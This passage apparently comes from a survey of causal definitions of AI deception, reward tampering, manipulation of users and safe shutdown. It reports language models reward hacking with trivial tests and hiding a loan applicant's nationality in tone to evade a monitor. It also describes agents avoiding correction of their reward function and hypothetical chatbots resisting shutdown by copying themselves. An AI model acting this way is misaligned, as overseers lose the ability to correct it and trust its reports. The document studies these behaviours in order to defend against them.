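We can test whether the weak defender intentionally causes the rival to leave it alone by comparing its policy of always defending with an honest policy, which defends when strong and retreats when weak. Always defending gives the defender $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ on average, while the honest policy gives $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. If the rival were guaranteed to leave weak defenders alone, the honest policy would give $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 3 = 3$, so the defender would have no reason to bluff. The defender therefore intends the rival to leave it alone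 when it is weak.

The rival has a false belief, which the defender doesn't share because it observes its own type. A weak defender that defends therefore meets all three conditions. A strong defender doesn't deceive anyone by defending, because the rival's belief is then true.

The philosophical definition requires the deceiver to intend to cause a false belief, but the causal definition requires only that $S$ intends $T$'s decision. This usually makes little difference, because $T$ bases the decision on the belief. But suppose a customer has read somewhere, incorrectly, that a phone is waterproof, and believes it. She won't pay full price, so the shop offers her a discount that it offers everyone, and she buys the phone. She wouldn't have bought it if she had known that it wasn't waterproof. The shop intended the sale, the customer has a false belief, and the shop doesn't share it, so all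 three conditions hold. Yet the shop did nothing to cause or encourage the belief. Many people would say that the shop took advantage of her mistake, or should have corrected it, but not that it deceived her by offering the discount. A stricter definition would require $S$ to influence the decision through the belief.

### Near misses

The definition should not count honest mistakes as deception. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a football referee who relies for offside calls on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. One day they wrongly report a player offside, and the referee rules accordingly. He would have ruled differently if he had seen that the player was onside, so he believes his ruling and is not deceiving anyone. A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks they take bribes, so he ignores them and disallows a valid goal.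 This mistake is his own fault, but it is still not deception because he believes what he says.

The behavioural definition of belief is less helpful when the agent would have acted the same way anyway. Suppose the defender in the game learns its strength from a scout but defends regardless of the report. If the scout wrongly reports that the defender is strong, we would say that the defender is sincerely mistaken. But it would also have defended after a report of weakness, so by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. This case still doesn't count as deception, because the condition about intention isn't met. An honest defender would have followed the scout's report and defended too, so bluffing made no difference to the rival's decision here.

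An agent can deceive without saying anything false. The weak defender, for example, says nothing. Starace and colleagues note that the definition of deception also covers true but misleading statements and strategic omissions. For a text-based role-playing game, they built a character that works out what a player wants, then steers the player towards something else while appearing helpful. In tests with language models as players, 95.8% of its deceptions used misdirection rather than fabrication, so a fact-checker would have missed nearly all of them.

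Under this definition of belief, an agent can't be deceived about something that makes no difference to its decisions, but it can still deceive others about it. If the rival were a pacifist who never attacks, it would have no belief about the defender's strength, because knowing the truth wouldn't change its decision. Nobody could deceive it about the defender's strength, even if it sincerely told its friends that the defender looked strong. The defender in the game defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't show any belief about its strength. This satisfies the condition that the deceiver doesn't believe it is strong. The philosophical definition also requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the falsehood, not that it believes the opposite.

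### Training agents not to bluff

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to prevent deception in small games. They trained one agent and gave the other a fixed policy from the Nash equilibrium.

The first method uses a path-specific objective, which ignores some of the causal paths by which an agent's decision affects its utility. In the bluffing game, the method removed the arrow from the defender's decision to the rival's during training. The defender could then gain only by choosing the action that suited its type, so it learned the honest policy. By the figures above, the honest policy lowers its average utility by 0.1 in the real game.

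The second method, called shielding, checks policies for deception before the agent adopts them. It starts with a policy known to be safe. When it finds a better policy, it tests the three conditions in every setting of the noise terms, and accepts the new policy only if that policy never deceives. Shielding also produced the honest policy in the bluffing game.

The methods gave different results in a second game, where one agent tells another which of three numbers has come up, and the other bets on it. The first agent usually gains if the bet is correct, but one time in ten, at random, it gains more if the other agent bets on the next number. Without a safeguard, it learned to lie on those occasions. The other agent still did best to trust it, since its reports were right 90% of the time and a guess would be right only a third of the time.

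Shielding produced an agent that always reported the right number. The agent trained with the path-specific objective learned nothing useful, because it could gain only by influencing the bet and the objective removed that influence. The path-specific objective prevents lying, but it also prevents informing, teaching and persuading.

These results are a proof of concept. Both games have a single round, and their best policies are easy to work out by hand. Checking every setting would be impractical in a large environment, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from. The checks also depend on the definitions being right. A shield using these three conditions would stop the shop from offering its discount.

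### A threshold for research

Starace and colleagues use the definition to decide which research needs special safeguards. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems from the market but exempts research on them. Starace and colleagues propose filling this gap with four risk levels, modelled on biosafety levels. The levels apply only to research on systems that meet the definition. They score each of these projects on five measures, such as how many people misuse could affect and whether the harm would be reversible, and a project's highest score determines its level. A program that bluffs in a game of Liar's Poker is at level 1, while one that helps lobbyists hide corporate interests in the wording of laws is at level 4.

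They chose this definition because evaluators can test it by changing a system's inputs, without making claims about mental states. It also distinguishes deception from persuasion, since a persuader, unlike a deceiver, acts as though the proposition it promotes is true.

However, when they apply the definition to algorithms, they add the condition that a deceptive algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". The weak defender fails this test because it would also defend if it were strong, so their version excludes the standard example of deception. They also assess intention "at the design level", by asking what the algorithm's structure is for. This is convenient for a committee reviewing a research proposal, but it replaces the system's reasons with its designer's. Applied strictly, it would miss deception that nobody designed, which is one of the paper's main concerns.

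*AI Deception* (2025) avoids the problem of attributing intentions by defining deception without them. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour. Suppose a car dealer's pricing program has learned from faulty data and overvalues every car it sells. Buyers believe its valuations and pay too much. By this definition the program is deceptive, although it may use the same valuations when it buys cars for the dealer. By the causal definition, it is mistaken but not deceptive. The broader definition is better for finding systems that harm buyers, but we can't use it to determine whether correcting the data would be enough to stop the harm.

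### Attributing beliefs to language models

To apply the causal definition to a language model, we need to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we often can't tell. A deception detector is a method for telling when a system is deceiving someone, for example from its internal activity. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues say there are too few of these.

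They agree that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does, but they object that this is hard to test in a language model. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know that it wants food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could contradict its words, so if it makes two incompatible statements, we may not know which one it believes.

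Another problem is that to find out what a model would do if it observed that a proposition was true, we have to put that information in its prompt, which may also affect the model in other ways. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying that it was Qwen, and they had trouble making it stop. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect.

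In other cases, the model may be treating the conversation as fiction. One test in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. After most MASK conversations, it identified itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing.

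The causal definition helps clarify the issue here, which is who the target is. If it is the fictional president, he has a false belief, but if it is a user who knows that the story is made up, nobody does. Whether the model intends to mislead anyone therefore depends on which target it represents itself as addressing, and we can't determine that from the reply alone.

Smith and colleagues also want to separate strategic deception from learned habits. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea what its owner believes. They suggest checking whether it changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. The causal definition doesn't make this distinction. It counts the dog as deceptive either way, because the dog intends the owner to open the door, the owner has a false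 belief about why it is whining, and the dog doesn't share that belief. The shop example has the same gap. The distinction matters for safety because a model that reasons about its overseers' beliefs could adapt when they change their checks.

One response is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to rely on the reasoning that models write down before they answer. Smith and colleagues think this is a sound source of labels for the models of 2025, but warn that future models may deceive without writing down a plan. A detector trained only on examples with written plans might miss such deception. Researchers can also train false beliefs into a model, but checking whether it holds them again requires knowing what it believes.

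*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example of a belief that seems to exist but doesn't. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. Suppose we repeat the game with no randomness in the model's replies before its final answer. The model is then in the same state each time the user asks for the number, so it can't have chosen a different number in each game, but its answers may still vary. A researcher who treats the answer as a report of an earlier choice could therefore accuse the model of lying about a choice it never made.

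Shkolnikov also suggests a test for a simulated stock trader that can trade on inside information and then lie to its manager. Denying a real trade protects the trader's profits, whereas confessing to one that didn't happen gains it nothing. If the model favours the false denial but not the false confession, this suggests that the benefit of misleading the manager affects its answer. Researchers should look at the probability of each answer, because random sampling can produce a lie even when the model strongly favours the truth. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that only looked deceptive, but also evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This suggests that at least some of the relevant counterfactuals can be tested, despite the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe.

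Developers could use a reliable lie detector to reduce deception during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests using a detector to choose which of a model's responses go to more expensive human reviewers. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from a detector's accuracy on known lies how well it would catch strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say there are too few reliable examples of strategic deception.

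### Training a system to be honest

Suppose an AI system knows more than its developers about something they can't observe. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting it to tell them what it believes "eliciting latent knowledge". A variable is latent here if the person asking the question can't observe it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem using two causal models, one of the real environment and one of the environment as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it matches the real environment. It is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's model, given what the agent has observed. For example, an agent that thinks there is a 60% chance that the sun is shining is honest if it says the sun is shining, even if it is wrong.

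This departs from the behavioural definition of belief with good reason. If a system only answers questions, and always says what its developers want to hear, its answers don't depend on what it knows. The behavioural definition would then give it no beliefs about the subjects of those questions, so there would be no latent knowledge to elicit.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers. An agent that pursues this reward should give its best guess at the truth, which is the honest answer. However, the reward actually depends on what the evaluator thinks is true.

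The paper's main example is an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. The agent might learn to say what it believes about the code, or it might become an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the engineer will conclude and says that. If the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent calls the code incorrect and the simulator calls it correct.

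Two theorems describe when training can produce the simulator:

- Suppose the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, such as always missing a certain kind of bug. The simulator then gets a higher reward than the honest agent on code with that bug. Every agent that is robustly capable, meaning that it finds an optimal policy under every change to the environment, is a simulator. Random slips are less dangerous, because the agent can't learn to predict them.
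- Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training, but would make some on other code. The honest agent and the simulator then give the same answers throughout training and get the same reward. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce either one.

The second theorem is that no training method of this kind can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. More feedback of the same sort helps only if it includes cases where the engineer's judgment is wrong, and in those cases the engineer would reward the wrong answer.

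Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables and understand questions in the same way. This excludes the harder case where an agent thinks in concepts its developers lack. The questions must also be about the values of variables, not about what causes what. The first theorem covers almost all models with a single decision, but only if the best policy depends on the environment and the decision affects nothing except utility. This could include an agent that judges code, but not one that rewrites it.

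The impossibility result also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that training doesn't favour one agent over another if they perform equally well. Real training methods may favour one kind, perhaps because it is simpler to learn, but the theorem doesn't show which. Developers could also try to choose between such agents using evidence from inside the system, since the result covers only methods that depend on its behaviour. They would need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which will probably be hard to validate, given Smith and colleagues' objection.

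## Reward tampering and manipulation of users

Developers often train an AI system with rewards, numbers that are supposed to be higher when it does its task better. In reinforcement learning, the system learns to maximise its total reward. Researchers have long worried that a capable system could raise its reward without doing the task. It might rewrite the program that computes the reward, feed that program false information, or influence the people whose ratings determine the reward. Similarly, in a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres by pressing a button became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

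*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) expresses this worry as claims about paths in a causal influence diagram. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with that function's input. Influencing people's feedback counts as tampering with the reward function, because the feedback trains or updates it. In each case, the paper checks whether a path leads from the agent's action to the reward through the part that could be tampered with, which is the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive.

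### A reward function within reach

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $A_t$ the agent's action, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function that the computer is running. The reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so an action can affect the next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The developers want the agent to use the path on the left. On the right-hand path, the agent changes what earns a reward.

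Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary optimal agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

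Their main remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At time $k$, the agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

$\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can't influence it. Later reward functions no longer appear in the sum, which removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward. Similarly, a reader who judges the future by her present tastes has no reason to take a pill that would make her love bad novels.

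However, a longer path remains. The reward function at time 2 determines what the agent will try to do then, so it still affects later states:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep its reward function unchanged. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The designers can prevent this by making the agent plan as if it would follow its current reward function at every later step, even though it won't if the function changes. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ in the agent's planning, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to the reward.

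The agent then collects diamonds, but only because the user stands on its shortest route to the rocks and corrects the reward function as the agent passes. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so it would collect rocks if the user stood in a far corner.

Another remedy gives the agent a reason to seek correction. The agent doesn't know which reward function the user intends, but it tries to maximise that function and treats the user's actions as evidence of what it is.

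| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Rewards as the computer will calculate them | makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, collects both |
| Rewards by its present function, expecting its goals to change | avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Rewards by its present function, ignoring that its goals may change | passes the user on its way, collects diamonds |
| Rewards by the function the user intends | goes to the user at once, collects diamonds |

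The agent in the bottom row has an incentive to gather information, so it might interrogate the user forcefully. It might also ignore a genuine correction if its model of user behavior is wrong, because it would then misjudge what the correction means.

Everitt and colleagues also state which arrows must be missing for the remedy to work. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The present reward function also must not reward the agent for having a particular reward function later. For an agent that expects its goals to change, the remedy also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

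### False inputs

Using the current reward function to evaluate future outcomes doesn't help if the agent can feed that function false inputs. If a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, its current reward function would reward the false position, so the car has no reason to drive. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The causal path now runs from the action to the reward through the relationship between the world and what the camera shows.

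Everitt and colleagues favour a solution that Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera can still correctly believe that there is no diamond in front of it, so it gets no reward for the picture. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. For a large neural network, reading the beliefs correctly is much the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which remains unsolved.

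None of these methods corrects a reward function that rewards the wrong thing. With such a reward function, an agent can get a high reward for useless behaviour without tampering with anything.

### Drawing whole safety proposals

The work on tampering is part of the larger project of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, in which Everitt and colleagues drew whole safety proposals as diagrams so that readers could compare them. The missing arrows in the last few pages show how this helps. Without a diagram, someone could easily propose current-reward-function optimisation and not notice that it fails when others can read the reward function.

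The diagrams don't always show what makes a proposal safe, though. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a diagram of an agent with a special safety layer, but notes that the same diagram also fits the agent without the layer, because the layer changes the functions and not the arrows. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that methods for making an agent indifferent to some event were much harder to draw than expected, and recommends using two diagrams for some agents. For example, the agent that ignores changes to its goals may need two because it plans in an imagined world where its present goals guide all its later actions, while in the real world its later goals guide them.

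### Delicate states

Developers can say that a reward function should match their intentions, but it is harder to say what a user's political opinions should be. They might not trust anyone to specify which opinions a recommender should encourage, or they might think it wrong to try.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Opinions are one example. Another is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately. They propose giving the agent no reason to influence the delicate part in any direction.

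They do this by changing what the agent maximises during training. Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the world and $\bar a$ a default action that the designers choose. The agent's score for an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility it would get if it took action $a$ but $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$. This is a path-specific objective, because it counts the action's effects on utility along every path except those through $Z$. The nested counterfactual is the same kind that defines an instrumental control incentive. There it serves to detect the incentive, and here it replaces the agent's objective.

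In the recommender example, the delicate variable is the user's opinion and the default is the neutral post, which leaves the user calm. The neutral post therefore scores $3 + 0 = 3$. The political post gets 4 clicks, but the objective doesn't count the 2 that come from agitation, so the post scores $2 + 0 = 2$. The recommender switches to the neutral post.

The earlier penalty of 3 for agitation also led the recommender to show the neutral post, but it gave the recommender a reason to keep users calm. Suppose the news has already agitated the user, and the recommender also has a soothing post with an appeal of 2.5. With the penalty, the neutral post is worth $3 + 2 - 3 = 2$ and the soothing post 2.5, so the recommender soothes the user. The path-specific objective counts the user as agitated whichever post the recommender shows, because the neutral post would leave them agitated. The recommender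 therefore gains nothing by changing the user's mood, even for the better. The neutral post scores 5 and the soothing post 4.5, so the recommender shows the neutral post.

### A separate model of the user

Everitt and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy for the same problem in *Agent Incentives*. Developers learn a model of the user's original opinions, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. If the model describes a calm user, it predicts 3 clicks for the neutral post and 2 for the political one, as above. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their method, in which the delicate variable stays at its initial value.

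The two methods differ when users' interests change on their own. Suppose a user takes up gardening during the year. The frozen model keeps predicting clicks based on her interests in January. A path-specific objective can instead use an estimate of how her interests would have developed under a harmless default policy, so the recommender can start showing her posts about gardening. That estimate requires a good enough simulation, whereas the frozen model requires only a record of her initial interests.

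The frozen model can also fail if developers fit it to ordinary click records without separating a post's appeal from its effect on mood. Suppose political posts get 4 clicks in those records and neutral posts get 3. A model that learned these numbers would again reward the recommender for agitating users, even though nobody updated the model afterwards. To remove the incentive, the model must predict how a calm user would respond to a political post.

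Path-specific objectives have a similar problem with data. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, over several time steps, no experiment on the real environment can measure the necessary effects without further assumptions. Developers can calculate the effects in a simulation or approximate them. The approximations Farquhar and colleagues recommend remove the incentive even when they are inaccurate, provided that the value substituted for the delicate variable doesn't depend on the agent's action.

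### What the experiments showed

In the first of two experiments, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. When the person's position is held fixed on the path, the short way appears worthless, so the agent goes the long way and gets 1.

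Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to bring about. But the objective would also give the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river.

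The second experiment used an existing simulation of a recommendation service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who like what they see come back more often, and all users grow more interested in the types of article they see. Several recommenders learn in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed recommenders to influence users' loyalty to the service. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy.

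Three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence each slowed the drift in preferences over 100 repetitions, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The rate at which loyalty changed stayed about the same, as intended. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

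### Influence without an incentive

The main objection to the approach is that an agent with no incentive to control a variable can still change it as a side effect, as the remaining drift illustrates. Suppose the political post has a catchy headline and an appeal of 4. The path-specific objective gives it 4 points and the neutral post 3, so the recommender shows the political post and agitates users. In the earlier section's terms, the impact incentive on the opinion remains. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a related problem in 2021. An agent may systematically influence a variable that is statistically related to its utility, even if it has no incentive to do so. For example, the articles that a user finds most interesting might also be the most likely to radicalise them.

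Farquhar and colleagues accept this and add a third condition. The method gives safe results only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides trying to change their minds.

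This is a reasonable defence against the worst cases. An optimiser that gains by changing opinions will search for the changes that gain it the most, and removing that incentive removes the reason to search. But the assumption is about people, so a diagram of the recommender can't show that it holds. It is false by design in the simulation, where users come to like whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree.

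Developers could also measure preference changes directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and to penalise changes that depart from a standard of safe ones. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed much closer to the standard than those without it. The penalty covers accidental influence, which path-specific objectives miss. But developers must specify which changes are safe, and the penalty creates an incentive for the recommender to steer preferences towards the standard.

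### What else manipulation involves

Even a recommender that deliberately changes opinions to get clicks might not be manipulating anyone in the ordinary sense. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found four elements in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The causal account is quite useful for the first two. The paper uses instrumental control incentives to express how a system gains by influencing people, and cites Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition as one promising approach to intent.

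They argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system might have too little data or training to act on its incentive. A language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative characters in novels, even though its training doesn't reward it for influencing readers. A diagram of the training objective alone would not show this risk.

The causal definitions so far don't include covertness. Carroll and colleagues say that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't, while people who are manipulated don't know about the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgments, often covertly. Both accounts depend on how the influence works on the person, but a causal path from post to opinion to clicks is the same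 whether the post contains a good argument or a trick.

Path-specific objectives that treat a user's beliefs as delicate remove the incentive to change those beliefs, whether by manipulation or by teaching. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses maths exercises for students, which is useful only because it changes what they believe. If its designers declared those beliefs delicate, the program would have no incentive to teach, like the agent in the betting game whose reports became useless. Designers could treat only some routes to a belief as delicate, such as those that bypass a person's reasoning, but they would then need a model with separate nodes for reasoning and for whatever bypasses it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw such boundaries cleanly, even between a person's beliefs and preferences.

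The choice of default raises a similar difficulty. To estimate how opinions would develop without the recommender, the designers must decide what would replace it, such as random posts, a feed with the newest posts first, or a competitor's service. If users would become more polarised under the chosen default, the method treats that polarisation as natural.

Carroll and colleagues also warn that a company's development process can bring back incentives that the training objective removed. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders on a path-specific objective, tries them on real users and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. Some will agitate users by accident, and those will tend to get more clicks. The selection process then favors agitation, even though no single recommender had an incentive to agitate anyone. To avoid this, the company would have to use the path-specific score to choose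 among the recommenders as well, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their simulation.

### A test on language models

So far the evidence has come from small simulated worlds. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used the same reasoning to train language models. It focused on reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward for behaviour its designers wouldn't want, and in particular on hacks that take several steps. A system might take a step that looks harmless but lets it collect the reward later.

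Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

| Training method | What the action at step $i$ is trained to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $r_i$ plus the expected rewards at all later steps |
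| MONA | $r^I_i + r^A_i$ |

The approval score is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in future. The system can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the diagrams to prove that an agent trained with MONA has an instrumental control incentive only on the current step's state and rewards. An ordinary agent also has one on all later states and rewards.

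They tested this on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and later for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Each method had ten training runs.

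In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs each, both methods kept the penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model with ordinary training made more correct decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

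It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed more doubt about those of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

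A third task used a simpler agent in a grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block entering the hole, so an agent that first obstructed the camera's view could score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct it, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

A further experiment with the loans showed that short-sighted training alone doesn't prevent the hack. The researchers kept the short-sighted training but based the approval score on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The model learned to hide the nationality again, as the causal analysis predicts, because the new approval score restores a path from the summary through the decision to the reward. This counts against the explanation that short-sighted training reduces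 hacking simply by producing agents that are weaker at everything.

The results support incentive analysis as a way to predict what training will produce, at least in three environments that the researchers designed so that the hack would earn more reward. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The agent also keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, as the theorem implies. And it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise in advance, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for more capable systems. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because the harm these could do is still limited.

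### Predictions with no stake in their effects

Predictions can also influence the world, and training can reward a predictor for that influence. A system that forecasts bank failures could improve its record by issuing alarming forecasts that lead people to withdraw their money. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that never gets this kind of feedback. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of using its predictions. If they later observe those effects, they may add them only as ordinary data for a new round of training.

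Bengio and colleagues treat a published prediction as an intervention on the world. The predictor may forecast the effects of that intervention, but its training may not use any signal from them. In an influence diagram, this removes every path from the prediction through the world to the objective. The methods above use the same idea, with MONA removing the paths through later steps and path-specific objectives removing those through a delicate variable. The rule about choosing between versions also covers selection that could reward a recommender for agitating users.

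Their safety argument needs more than the missing path, however, because a predictor could still be dangerous by accident. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training objective equally well, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If one such predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. Because the path is missing, training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, which is a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. The missing path gives no information about $R_{\text{shell}}$, for which Bengio and colleagues argue that serious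 harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance.

The second factor, like stability in the work on delicate states, concerns what happens when nothing pushes the system towards harm. The argument is most plausible for harms that need a long series of misleading answers, and the paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The paper gives requirements for a predictor rather than a finished design, so only argument supports the claim that both factors are small.

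Removing the incentive doesn't always settle which prediction to publish. Suppose forecasting a 90% chance of a bank's failure would cause a panic that made 90% correct, while forecasting 5% would keep customers calm and make 5% correct. Either forecast would be accurate if published, and the predictor has no preference between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the program that surrounds the predictor, and that program must use explicit criteria that people can audit.

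## Human control and safe shutdown

The last few sections covered an agent's incentives to control the world around it. People also want to keep control over the agent, and above all to be able to switch it off. This is a separate problem, because a recommender with no incentive to influence its users' opinions might still keep running after its operators told it to stop.

The requirement that people be able to switch a system off safely combines several requirements. Suppose developers train a chatbot to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might ignore a user who tells it to stop. It might stop whenever it is told to, but steer conversations so that users never tell it. It might close the window when told to, but only after opening another in which a copy of it keeps running. Or it might take over a user's accounts and passwords, so that switching it off would do more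 damage than leaving it on.

### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a chatbot of this kind to turn these demands into formal conditions. Their model, a shutdown game, is a structural causal influence model in which an agent makes two decisions and a person makes a request in between. It contains a directed path through five variables:

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

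$D_1$ is what the agent does before the request. $H$ is the request, which is 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "carry on". $D_2$ is the agent's response. $S$ is 0 if the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down. $U$ is the person's utility, not the agent's, and 0 is a neutral level. The model keeps $D_2$ separate from $S$ because an agent might try to stop after leaving a copy of itself running.

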